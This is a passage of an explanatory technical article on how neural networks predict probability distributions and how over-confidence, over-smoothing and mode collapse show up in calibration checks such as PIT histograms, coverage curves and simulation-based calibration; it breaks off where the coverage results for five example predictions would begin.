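# Calibration of neural predictive distributions: how over-confidence, over-smoothing and mode collapse show up in coverage, entropy, overlap and divergence

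## What does it mean for a network to predict a distribution, and how can the prediction be wrong?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Engineers train it by changing the weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. The simplest networks return one answer for each input. Many networks instead return a probability distribution over all possible answers, so a user can see how likely each one is. Calibration is, roughly, how well these predicted probabilities agree with the outcomes that follow.

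Predicting a single value can leave out important information. Suppose this morning's readings show an approaching cold front, and on mornings like this the front passes before noon about half the time. The noon temperature is around 8°C if the front has passed and around 16°C if it hasn't. The average, 12°C, hardly ever occurs on such days. A better forecast is a curve with two humps, called modes, one at 8°C and the other at 16°C. Statisticians call this curve a conditional density. It is conditional because it depends on the input (the morning's readings), and it is a density because the area under it over any interval equals the probability that the outcome lands in that interval. The curve's height is not a probability and can exceed 1 where the curve is narrow.

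Each input x has two such curves. The target conditional, p(y|x), is the true distribution of the outcome y given x. The predicted conditional, q(y|x), is the distribution that the network outputs. Ideally the two would be identical, but we can't check this directly. Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* that real data typically hold at most one outcome for any given input.

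Simulation-based inference, a method from the natural sciences, gets around part of this difficulty. *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026) describes how a scientist picks parameters, such as cosmological densities or the masses of two merging black holes, runs a simulator to produce synthetic data, and repeats this many times. A network then learns from these pairs to predict a distribution over parameters from data. Here y stands for the parameters, x for the data, and p(y|x) is the Bayesian posterior. The simulator can supply as many pairs as the available computing power allows, which makes the field a good place to test calibration.

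### How networks output a distribution

Ordinary training minimises the average squared gap between a network's output and the outcome, which does not yield a distribution. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) splits this error into the squared distance between the output and the conditional average, and the variance of the outcomes around that average. The network's weights affect only the squared distance, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output becomes the conditional average, which is 12°C for the cold front. The remaining error gives a variance, and one can draw a bell curve with that variance around the average. But least squares gives the same curve for any target distribution with the same mean and variance, including one with two humps.

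If the possible answers form a finite list, the fix is simple. The network returns a raw score z_k for each answer k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q(k|x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are all positive and sum to 1. Image classifiers work this way, and so do most language models, which give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The user can read each probability directly from the output.

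For a continuous outcome, the simplest option is a Gaussian head, a final layer that outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Below, N(m, v) stands for the Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the square of the standard deviation. Its density takes one line to compute but has only one peak.

Bishop's own proposal, the mixture density network, adds several bell curves together:

$$q(y|x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m(x)\, N\big(y;\, \mu_m(x),\, \sigma_m^2(x)\big)$$

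For a single continuous outcome, the network has 3M outputs: a weight π, a mean and a standard deviation for each of the M components. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, and an exponential keeps the standard deviations positive. With enough components and hidden units, the network can approximate any conditional density as closely as desired, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find the approximation. The design is still in use, and the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) teaches it as a way to show both the scatter and the separate groups of values in data.

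A normalizing flow takes another route. It starts from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and pushes it through a chain of invertible transformations, which *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) compares to a fluid flowing through a set of tubes. The network controls the transformations, and the input x steers the network. To find the density at some y, as *Normalizing Flows* (2019) explains, one runs the chain backwards to the starting point z and corrects for the stretching along the way:

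$$\log q(y|x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial y}\right|$$

A flow's chain of transformations lowers the density where it stretches space and raises it where it squeezes space. Amerio notes that flows give exact log-probabilities in a single pass but require invertible architectures.

Flow matching and diffusion drop that restriction. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) describes flow matching as drawing a noise value y₀ and a real outcome y₁, picking a point y_t = (1−t)y₀ + t·y₁ on the straight line between them, and training a network v to predict the velocity y₁ − y₀ from y_t and the time t. In the conditional version, the network also receives x. To generate a sample, one starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 by solving an ordinary differential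 equation (ODE). A diffusion model learns a related quantity, the score, which *StAD* (2026) defines as the gradient of the log density at each stage of a process that gradually turns data into noise. Sampling again means solving a differential equation, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) stresses, which makes it slow.

Whether these models have a density that one can evaluate is partly a question of money. In principle they do. One follows the ODE backwards from y₁ to its noise value y₀ and adds up how much the velocity field spreads or squeezes the points around it (its divergence):

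$$\log q(y_1|x) = \log p_0(y_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{div}\, v(y_t, t, x)\, dt$$

Ai and colleagues report that computing one accurate density value usually takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations. For diffusion models, the value is typically only approximate, because both the learned score and the numerical solution contain errors (*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, 2026). Many newer versions generate samples in a few steps, but most of those can no longer compute the density. Ai and colleagues restore it by training the network to predict the accumulated divergence as an extra output, which reduces the number of evaluations by about two orders of magnitude.

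Zhao and colleagues call a model implicit if one can draw samples from it but cannot evaluate its density q. *Conditional Density Estimation with Neural Networks* (Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) puts networks that generate images from hidden random variables in this group. The checks a user can run are limited by what the model provides. Softmax outputs, Gaussian heads, mixture density networks and normalizing flows give a density with little computation, flow matching and diffusion give samples and a density that takes a lot of computation, and implicit models give only samples.

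### Entropy, log loss, divergence and regions

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\int p(y|x)\, \log p(y|x)\, dy$$

Entropy is higher for a wide, flat density than for a narrow one. It can be negative for continuous outcomes, which is harmless. Entropy is computed from a single distribution, so H(q) alone does not measure whether q is right.

Log loss brings in the outcomes. It is the average of minus log q at the values of y that really occur:

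$$L(p, q) = -\int p(y|x)\, \log q(y|x)\, dy$$

Log loss is high when the network gave little density to what happened. In practice, one estimates its expected value by averaging over test cases, which does not require knowing the true distribution p. Most of these networks also minimise log loss in training; the main exceptions are flow matching and diffusion. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) classes it as a proper loss, meaning that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution.

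The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the remaining gap between the two distributions:

$$KL(p\|q) = \int p(y|x)\, \log \frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\, dy$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution p and the predicted distribution q is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of p and q. The forward divergence, KL(p||q), is large when q puts too little probability where p has a lot, while the reverse, KL(q||p), is large when q puts probability where p has little.

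Log loss equals the entropy plus the forward divergence, H(p) + KL(p||q). Since H(p) does not depend on the network, lowering the log loss lowers the forward divergence by the same amount, and Rothfuss and colleagues use this identity to justify training by maximum likelihood. Without knowing H(p), though, we can't tell whether a log loss of 2.0 comes from a perfect network on a noisy problem or a bad network on an easy one. Zhao and colleagues make the same complaint about loss functions in general, which let a practitioner rank models but not see whether the best one so far is close enough.

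The last tool is a region and not a number. The highest-density region (HPD region) at level 1−α, for instance 90%, is the set

$$C = \{\, y : q(y|x) \ge c \,\}$$

where c is the largest threshold at which the set still holds a share 1−α of the mass. Deliu and Liseo (2024), in *Alternative Approaches for Computing Highest-Density Regions*, note its distinctive property: of all the sets that hold that share, it is the smallest. For a density with several modes it may consist of separate pieces. In the temperature example a 90% HPD region would be one interval around 8 and another around 16. The more familiar equal-tailed interval, which cuts 5% off each end, would run straight across the gap and include 12.

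To compute the region, one can draw many samples from q, evaluate the density at each and sort the values. For a 90% region, the threshold is the value that a tenth of them fall below. If only samples are available, one must first estimate the density, usually by placing a small bump on each sample and adding the bumps up, and the region then depends on the width of the bumps. Deliu and Liseo applied three published choices of width to 200 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, an easy case, and got three 95% regions that excluded different points.

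### Calibration, sharpness and two kinds of uncertainty

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, calls a forecasting method calibrated if events that it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which the method forecasts a 70% chance of rain. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) distinguishes calibration, a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, from sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, which can be measured without the outcomes. It recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

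The order of priority matters because each property is easy to achieve on its own. A forecaster can be sharp just by issuing narrow intervals. Kuleshov and Deshpande show a time-series forecast in which half of the points fall outside the network's 90% intervals. Calibration alone is nearly as easy. Gneiting and colleagues give an example in which a number μ is drawn from N(0,1) each day, and the day's outcome is then drawn from N(μ,1). An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues N(μ,1), while a "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and issues N(0,2) every day. Over many days the outcomes follow N(0,2), so the second forecaster is calibrated in the usual sense, but its forecast on any single day is wrong and has twice the variance that the available information calls for.

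Calibration, as people usually test it, concerns averages over many inputs. Requiring q to agree with p at each input is a much stronger condition.

Uncertainty can come from randomness in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) or from ignorance about the model (epistemic uncertainty). The two humps of the temperature forecast reflect aleatoric uncertainty, because both outcomes are possible given only the morning's readings. *Bayesian Neural Networks vs. Mixture Density Networks* associates each kind with a type of network.

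That 2025 comparison describes a Bayesian neural network as having a probability distribution over its weights, which expresses epistemic uncertainty, and a mixture density network as outputting a density over y, which expresses aleatoric uncertainty.

You cannot tell from a single q whether it is reliable. In *A Multimodal Conditional Mixture Model with Distribution-Level Physics Priors*, Han and Bahmani (2026) trained the same mixture density network several times on shock-wave data for silicon carbide, each time from different random starting weights. The predictions differed between runs, mostly in ranges with few data, but each run still returned a definite density there. One remedy is to average the densities of several networks, which widens q where they disagree. The averaged density is then too wide when compared with p, even if the extra width reflects sparse data rather than a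 bad fit.

"Randomness in the world" is also a slightly loose phrase. A black hole's mass is fixed, and the spread of a posterior over it reflects what the data leave uncertain. The target p(y|x) also depends on what x contains, so adding a radar image of the front to x might well reduce two humps to one.

### Five predictions for one target

A small example makes the possible failures concrete. At one particular input, let the target be half N(−3,1) and half N(3,1):

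$$p(y|x) = \tfrac{1}{2} N(-3, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2} N(3, 1)$$

This is the cold front example with simpler numbers. The density is about 0.20 at each peak and about 0.004 at zero, and only about 2% of outcomes fall between −1 and 1. Han and Bahmani give the standard formulas for a mixture's moments. The mean is ½(−3) + ½(3) = 0. The average of y² is ½(1+9) + ½(1+9) = 10, and since the mean is zero, the variance is also 10.

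Now suppose that five networks make the following predictions at this input.

| Prediction | q at this input | Mean | Variance | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ N(−3, 1) + ½ N(3, 1) | 0 | 10 | None |
| B | ½ N(−3, 0.25) + ½ N(3, 0.25) | 0 | 9.25 | Over-confidence |
| C | N(3, 1) | 3 | 1 | Mode collapse: support loss |
| D | N(0, 10) | 0 | 10 | Over-smoothing |
| E | 0.1 N(−3, 1) + 0.9 N(3, 1) | 2.4 | 4.24 | Mode collapse: weight misallocation |

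Prediction A is exact and serves as the baseline.

Prediction B has both modes in the right places and the right proportions, but each has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, which makes it half as wide and twice as tall as in the target. This is over-confidence, which Zhao and colleagues call underdispersion. Because q is more concentrated than p, true outcomes fall outside its prediction regions too often. The error barely changes the overall variance (9.25 instead of 10), because most of the variance comes from the distance between the modes, not their width.

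Prediction C matches the right-hand mode perfectly and leaves out the other one. Mode collapse means losing or under-weighting some of the peaks of p, and C shows the severe form, support loss, in which a mode gets no mass. Because C is Gaussian, its density never reaches exactly zero, but it is only about six billionths at −3, and half of all outcomes occur on that side. C is also over-confident in the literal sense, since it is far more concentrated than the target. The labels overlap, which is one reason it is hard to tell the failures apart with a single check.

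Prediction D is a single broad bell curve with the target's mean and variance, which is the curve Bishop's least-squares argument leads to at this input. Comparing only means and variances would show no error, but D's shape is very different from the target's. D puts about 25% of its mass between −1 and 1, where the target has 2%, and it peaks at zero, close to the least likely value between the target's two modes. A distribution is over-smoothed if it is more spread out than p or fills the gaps between p's modes. D is over-smoothed because it fills the gap.

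Flexible models can also over-smooth. Han and Bahmani compared a 457-parameter mixture density network with a 521-parameter flow-matching model on a system that, at one setting, has three steady states, near −0.9, 0 and 0.9. After 20,000 training steps each, the mixture network resolved all three states, while the flow-matching model put noticeable probability mass between them. Han and Bahmani did little tuning and caution that flow matching may do better elsewhere, so this example is weak evidence about the method in general.

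Prediction E has both modes, with the correct centres and widths, but gives them the wrong weights, 0.9 at 3 and 0.1 at −3. This is weight misallocation, the milder form of mode collapse. In the weather example, the forecast would give the front a 10% chance of passing before noon when the real chance is 50%. A plot of 1,000 samples from E would show two clean clusters in the right places, but the left one would have about 100 points instead of about 500.

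## Why do networks come out over-confident, over-smoothed or short of modes?

With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and a perfect optimiser, training on log loss would produce prediction A, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true distribution. Actual training meets none of these conditions, and sometimes it minimises a different loss. Which of the wrong predictions results depends largely on how training differs from this ideal.

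### Narrow peaks at the training points

Real data usually contain only one training example at each input. A network with a Gaussian head can then lower its training loss by moving the mean μ(x) onto the observed outcome and shrinking the standard deviation σ(x). With σ = 0.01, the density at that outcome is about 40 and the log loss is −3.7, and shrinking σ further lowers the loss without limit. But a new outcome at the same input, one unit away from the first, would have a log loss of about 5,000.

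Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, describe the problem in terms of two averages. Neural posterior estimation is the form of simulation-based inference in which a network outputs the posterior directly and learns it by log loss. Ideally it would minimise the population risk L(q), the average loss over every pair the simulator could produce, which equals the expected forward KL divergence plus a constant. In practice it minimises the empirical risk L_n(q), the average over n simulated pairs. For a network chosen in advance, the empirical risk is right on average. Training, however, picks whichever network scores best on this particular sample, and part of that score is luck:

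$$E\big[\min_q L_n(q)\big] \le \min_q L(q)$$

So the lowest training loss is, on average, no higher than the lowest loss any candidate network could reach on fresh data, and usually lower. With log loss, a network can reach such a low training loss by concentrating density around the training pairs, which is over-confidence, as in prediction B.

Laplante and colleagues propose a remedy that also tests the explanation. They add a penalty equal to ε times the typical slope of the log density at the training pairs. The slope is steep around a narrow peak, so narrow peaks incur a larger penalty. On a predator–prey model with 2,048 simulations, a small ε left a large gap between training loss and test loss. Raising ε narrowed the gap, and the test loss was lowest at ε = 0.14. Above that value the gap kept shrinking, but the test loss rose because the posteriors became too wide. Their main benchmarks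 used no early stopping or other regularisation, so the ordinary networks in them probably over-fit more than a careful user's would.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is much less sensitive to this kind of over-fitting than the log loss. It measures the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the observed outcome. In the example with σ = 0.01, the fresh outcome one unit away has a CRPS of about 1 but a log loss of 5,000. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (Dumbre and Dube, 2026) reports that when networks predicting particle jets were trained past their best point, the likelihood got worse while the CRPS barely changed.

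### One peak for two modes

Over-smoothing can occur with any amount of data. Winheim, Amirkhanian and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Regression via Neural Network Ensembles*, point out that minimising squared error is the same as maximising a Gaussian likelihood with a fixed variance. If the network also chooses the variance, its average log loss at one input is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{E\big[(y-\mu)^2\big]}{2\sigma^2}$$

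This is lowest when μ is the conditional mean and σ² the conditional variance, so a Gaussian head ends up at prediction D, just as least squares does. D is the best fit possible with a single Gaussian, so better optimisation would not improve it.

Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, tested this on a problem with a known answer. They drew y uniformly between −5 and 5 and set x = y² plus a little noise, so when x = 4, y is near −2 or 2. After training on 50,000 pairs, ordinary regression predicted roughly zero at every input. A Gaussian head predicted a single wide peak near zero wherever the true posterior had two peaks. A mixture density network with the same hidden layers and two components recovered both peaks. The Gaussian network had 50,050 parameters and the mixture network 50,566, so the form of the output explains the difference, not network size.

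Putting a distribution over the weights doesn't help either. Winheim and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian likelihood on data that split into two branches, and its predictions averaged the two. They call this a consequence of the assumed likelihood, not an error.

### Covering every mode or settling on one

D covers both modes badly, while C covers only one but fits it perfectly. Whether D or C has the lower loss depends on which direction of the KL divergence training minimizes. The forward divergence averages log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, so a region where p has mass and q has almost none adds a lot to the divergence. The reverse divergence averages log(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q, so a mode that q has dropped adds nothing, because q never produces samples there.

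The weights of the two modes make this exact enough to calculate. Suppose q has the right centres and widths but puts weight w on the left mode and 1−w on the right. The modes hardly overlap, so p/q is about 1/(2w) around the left one and 1/(2(1−w)) around the right one:

$$KL(p\|q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{2w} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{2(1-w)}$$

$$KL(q\|p) \approx w\log(2w) + (1-w)\log\big(2(1-w)\big)$$

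Both expressions are zero at w = ½. As w goes to zero, the forward expression grows without limit, although in an exact calculation the thin tail of the right-hand peak eventually stops the growth at about twelve times log 2. The reverse expression rises only to log 2, or about 0.69, so losing half of the outcomes carries a modest, fixed penalty under the reverse divergence.

Now let q be a single Gaussian. Minimising the forward divergence is the same as minimising log loss, so D is again the minimum. The reverse divergence for D is high, at 0.94, because D puts a quarter of its mass in the gap where p is close to zero. A Gaussian on one mode has a reverse divergence of only log 2, about 0.69, so the minimum is close to C or its mirror image. If q can match p exactly, both divergences have the same minimum, and the choice between them matters only when training stops early or gets stuck.

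Forward KL needs samples from p, which training pairs provide. Reverse KL needs only samples from q and a formula for log p, up to a constant, so it suits targets that are hard to sample from. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) analyses such a case, in which the algorithm keeps the mixture components fixed and adjusts only their weights. When the components are narrow, small differences in distance produce huge differences in log density. The gradients for the weights then differ so much that a few steps push the weights close to 0 or 1. Widening the components, or penalising weights with low entropy, counteracts this.

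### Components that stop contributing

Networks that learn from pairs by log loss minimise the forward divergence, so they ought to cover every mode. Mixture density networks often fail to, and the reason lies in the optimisation. For one training outcome y, the share of the density that comes from component k is its responsibility:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\pi_k\, N(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, N(y;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}$$

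Gradient descent moves the mean μ_k in proportion to ρ_k (y − μ_k)/σ_k², where ρ_k is the component's responsibility for y. A component that starts far from the data has a responsibility near zero, so it hardly moves. A component that has grown wide enough to cover two modes also moves slowly, because its update is divided by a large σ_k². Two components that start in the same place get the same updates, so they stay together and act as one Gaussian.

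Initialisation matters a lot as a result. On their two-peaked problem, Baattrup and colleagues found that mixture networks with default random starting weights often ended up with one effective peak. Starting the two means at −1 and +1 prevented this in all five runs. For mixtures with many components, *Guidance Without Labels* (2026) instead starts with a width of about 3,000, far beyond the spread of the data, so every component has the same responsibility and takes part in training from the first step.

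More data would not remove the bad solutions. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) proves that with three or more well-separated components, the likelihood can have local maxima arbitrarily worse than the truth, even with infinite data. In its example, two true centres lie fairly close together and a third lies far away. One fitted component sits between the close pair, and the other two sit on the distant centre. *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Chen and Xi, 2020) shows that for sufficiently separated components, all local minima of the log loss have this form, with some fitted components each covering several true ones and others sharing a single true one.

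At each of these minima, the mixture covers every true mode at least partly. A bad mixture fit is therefore usually closer to D than to C, although papers on mixture networks tend to call it mode collapse.

Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, measured how often mode collapse happens. Their data had two equally likely branches, π sin(x) and its mirror image, so the ideal mixture weights were one half each, with an entropy of 0.693. Ordinary log-loss training gave average entropies of 0.416, 0.555 and 0.413 at three learning rates, with standard deviations of 0.31 to 0.38 over five runs. These averages are about what we would expect if two, one and two of the five runs, respectively, had collapsed completely and the rest had succeeded. Fitting a plain mixture to two separate Gaussians worked at low learning rates, but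 at a rate of 0.1 the entropy fell to 0.010.

Chen and colleagues' remedy rescales each component's gradient by its variance and divides by its weight, so that wide or low-weight components move faster. With this change, the entropy was 0.693 in every setting of the two-branch problem. On the Boston house-price data, however, the new method had a worse test log loss than ordinary training with three of the four optimisers they tried. They attributed this to over-fitting, so better optimisation can bring back the first problem.

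Flows can lose modes too. In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026), continuous normalizing flows were trained to transport one Gaussian mixture onto another. Some runs settled into stable solutions with low-rank weight matrices, which act along only a few independent directions, and these runs merged or lost modes.

### Smoothing across neighbouring inputs

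The discussion so far has treated each input separately, but a network has to share what it learns between inputs. Neural networks tend to fit broad trends before fine detail, so a network whose training stops early treats nearby inputs too much alike. In ordinary regression, this makes the predicted mean too smooth. In *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*, Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that in conditional flow matching it also makes the predicted distribution too wide.

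Their main test drew x uniformly between 0 and 1 and set

$$y = \sin(10x) + \sin(75x) + \text{noise}$$

with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. The target thus has a single peak of constant width at every input, and the only difficulty is the fast wave. They smoothed the flow's velocity field along x in three ways:

- stopping a neural network early, at several points in training
- adding a penalty λ(∂v/∂x)² on how quickly the velocity v changes with x
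- replacing the network with kernel ridge regression, a classical smoother, at several strengths

The average predicted variance fell steadily in all three cases as the smoothing decreased. The neural networks received a fresh batch of 4,096 examples at every step, so a shortage of data can't explain the extra width of their predictions. Three other target functions, including a simple step, showed the same pattern.

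Across all these functions, methods and smoothing levels, the excess variance correlated strongly with the squared bias of the predicted mean (Pearson 0.85). Most points lay near or above the line where the two are equal. The correlation comes from pooling quite different settings, and the amount of smoothing drives both quantities, so it is weak evidence about whether the excess variance is larger at the individual inputs where the error is larger. Sharma and colleagues checked individual inputs on three reinforcement-learning tasks, and the variance again tended to be larger where the squared error was larger.

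The explanation starts from a point partway along the path from noise to outcome. A smoothed velocity at that point averages the velocities that belong to neighbouring inputs, and each neighbour counts in proportion to how often its own paths pass through the point. Under simplifying assumptions, following these velocities to the end gives a blend of the neighbours' true distributions:

$$q(y|x) = \int p(y|x')\, W(x'|x)\, dx'$$

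Here W says how much weight the input x′ gets in the prediction for x. The variance of such a blend is the average noise variance nearby plus the variance of the neighbouring means. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

$$E[\mathrm{Var}_q] \ge E[\mathrm{Var}_p] + E[\mathrm{bias}^2]$$

To see why, suppose smoothing shrinks a single wave sin(ωx) to s·sin(ωx), with s between 0 and 1. The average squared bias is (1−s)²/2. The variation lost from the mean reappears as variance equal to (1−s²)/2. This variance is larger than the squared bias by s(1−s), which is never negative. If the wave disappears entirely (s = 0), both equal ½.

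The inequality holds on average but not at every input, and the proof applies to an idealised smoother, not an arbitrary neural network. Sharma and colleagues checked the idealisation by fitting a blend of this kind to networks they had trained. The blend matched the networks' velocities well over most of the path and less well near the end, though the final distributions looked very similar.

They then compared the flow with four standard methods, this time with noise of only 0.1: a Gaussian head, Monte Carlo dropout (which averages predictions while randomly switching off units), an ensemble of five networks, and a Bayesian neural network. For a fair comparison, they picked a stage of training at which each method had an average squared bias of roughly 0.45 to 0.5, about what results from missing the fast wave altogether. The four standard methods widened their predictions around the smoothed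 mean. The flow put much of its probability mass near the top and bottom of the oscillation, where most true outcomes lie because a sine wave changes slowly there.

At this stage the flow was far too wide. By the inequality, its average variance should be at least 0.01 + 0.457, which gives a standard deviation of almost 0.7, compared with 0.1 for the noise. Yet its 75%, 90% and 95% intervals contained close to the stated share of outcomes throughout the under-fitted phase, while those of the other four methods were well off. Uncertainty about the target that more training would remove (epistemic uncertainty) looks like randomness in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), and a user who sees only q can't tell which it is.

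### How a distribution can be too wide and still have the right coverage

An example resolves the apparent contradiction. Suppose three kinds of input are equally common and have the targets N(−3,1), N(0,1) and N(3,1). A network that fails to tell them apart outputs the equal mixture of the three targets for every input. The mixture has variance 7, while each target has variance 1. The central 90% interval of the mixture runs from about −4.04 to 4.04. It contains 85% of the outcomes for each of the two outer kinds and almost 100% for the middle kind, so its average coverage is 90%.

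Average coverage is correct because the outcomes of the whole group follow the mixture, so any region with 90% of the mixture's mass contains 90% of them. A single Gaussian around the smoothed mean is not guaranteed to have correct coverage, even with the same variance, because its shape differs from the mixture's. The extreme case is a model that ignores its input, like the climatological forecaster. Dumbre and Dube make the point about a sampler of particle jets, and Laplante and colleagues make it about using the prior as the posterior.

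In a real flow, the neighbourhoods overlap and change from one input to the next, so the match is only approximate, and Sharma and colleagues offer no proof of coverage. Their empirical evidence is fairly broad, covering three reinforcement-learning tasks, three datasets on how cells respond to genes, cytokines or drugs, and a robot that pushes a block. On held-out data, coverage stayed roughly at or above the stated level until the networks began to over-fit, then dropped. On the training data it stayed high throughout, so the drop is visible only on held-out data.

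Flow matching can also produce regions that contain the truth too rarely. Baattrup and colleagues found this when they reconstructed pairs of top quarks from simulated collisions, while a normalizing flow with an exact density came much closer to the correct coverage. They suggest that approximate density values may be partly responsible, since their regions depend on the density. Sharma and colleagues instead built their regions from quantiles or samples.

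## What do the standard calibration checks test?

One outcome at one input can hardly refute a prediction. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) points out that a density that is positive everywhere is compatible with any single value. The standard checks therefore pool many inputs. Most of them turn each pair of prediction and outcome into a number between 0 and 1 that would be uniformly distributed if q equalled p, then test whether the numbers are uniform. These checks differ in how they compute the number.

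### The PIT histogram

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the predicted cumulative probability at the observed outcome:

$$u = F_q(y|x) = \int_{-\infty}^{y} q(t|x)\, dt$$

Suppose a forecast is Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the outcome is 13. Then u, the probability the forecast gave to a lower value, is 0.93. If the forecasts are right, outcomes fall below the predicted 30% point 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage, so u is uniform. To run the check, one computes u for every test case and plots a histogram, which should be flat.

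*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) gives the usual reading of the histogram of u. A U shape means the predictions are too narrow, since too many outcomes land in their tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means the predicted mean is biased. If the outcome is discrete, F jumps, and picking u at random within the jump keeps it uniform.

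These shapes describe errors in the width or position of a single peak. The histograms look different when the target has two peaks, as the five predictions for ½N(−3,1) + ½N(3,1) show. If we could draw many outcomes at that one input, the height of the histogram at u would be p/q at the corresponding y. For B, whose peaks are too narrow, the outcomes pile up at 0, ½ and 1, forming one U per mode. For C, which lacks the left mode, half of the outcomes sit almost exactly at 0 and the rest are flat. The broad Gaussian D gives two humps near 0.15 and 0.85 with almost nothing between them. For E, which gives the left mode a weight of 0.1, half of the outcomes fall between 0 and 0.1.

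### The coverage curve

A coverage curve shows whether a 90% interval contains 90% of the outcomes, which is what most users want to know. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) made this the working definition of calibration for neural networks that predict continuous values, in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. For each level λ, the curve plots the share of outcomes that fall inside the central λ interval of their predictions, which leaves out equal probability on each side. The curve should follow the diagonal. If it falls below, the intervals are too narrow, and if it rises above, they are too wide.

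The coverage curve can be computed from the PIT values alone. Valentin folds each value around the middle, v = |2u − 1|. The outcome of 13 has v = 0.87, so it lies inside every central interval of level 87% or more. In general, y is in the level-λ interval exactly when v ≤ λ, so the coverage curve is the cumulative distribution of v. Folding loses the sign of an error, and a slight bias can disappear from the curve because it adds about as many cases at one end of the PIT histogram as it removes at the other.

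Even a perfect network has a wobbly curve on a finite test set. Valentin uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which allows for the largest gap anywhere along the curve. With N independent cases, a perfect network's curve stays within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2N}}$$

of the diagonal at least 95% of the time. This is 0.14 for 100 cases and 0.07 for 365. A test set of 100 can thus detect only gross errors. Checking ten levels separately at the 5% significance level would be worse, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 40% if the tests were independent.

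With very large test sets, the checks have the opposite problem, because they reject every network that is not perfectly calibrated. Valentin suggests fixing in advance how much miscalibration is acceptable, typically between 1 and 5 percentage points. This is reasonable engineering practice, though whether a network passes then depends largely on the chosen tolerance.

### Ranks among posterior samples

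Many models give samples but no cumulative distribution. Simulation-based calibration, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, replaces u with a rank:

1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with it to get a data set.
3. Draw L samples from the predicted posterior for those data.
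4. Count how many samples are smaller than the true value. This is its rank, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat N times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is correct, the true value and the L samples come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the L+1 possible ranks and the rank histogram is flat. As L grows, the rank divided by L approaches the PIT value, so the histogram's shapes have the same meaning as in a PIT histogram. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow on average, and a hump means they are too wide. A tilt towards high ranks means the samples are too low.

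The repetition is essential because a test on one known truth can reject correct code or pass faulty code, as Talts and colleagues show. A correct posterior sometimes misses the truth, and a far too wide one rarely does. In one of their tests, they drew a regression coefficient from a prior with standard deviation 10 but fitted the model with a prior of standard deviation 1. The ranks formed a clear U, although the computation was exact. The check therefore detects mistakes in the model code as well as in the algorithm.

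Samples from a Markov chain resemble their neighbours, which produces spikes at both ends of the rank histogram that look like over-confidence, so one has to thin the chain first. Noise in the bar heights can also hide small errors. With 1,000 repetitions of a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, the histogram looked fine, and only the cumulative plot showed a slight excess of low ranks.

### Coverage of highest-density regions

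Ranks and central intervals apply to one quantity at a time, and central intervals suit distributions with a single peak. B's central 90% interval runs from −3.64 to 3.64, including the gap between its two peaks, and covers 74% of outcomes. Its 90% highest-density region consists of two short intervals and covers only 59%, which shows the over-confidence much more clearly.

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to measure a region's coverage without constructing the region. The method draws samples from q and computes the fraction g that have higher density under q than the true outcome. The outcome lies in the 90% region exactly when g is at most 0.9, so one set of samples gives the whole coverage curve. The method works in any number of dimensions but needs q's density.

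For the five predictions, again with many outcomes at the one input, the coverage is as follows.

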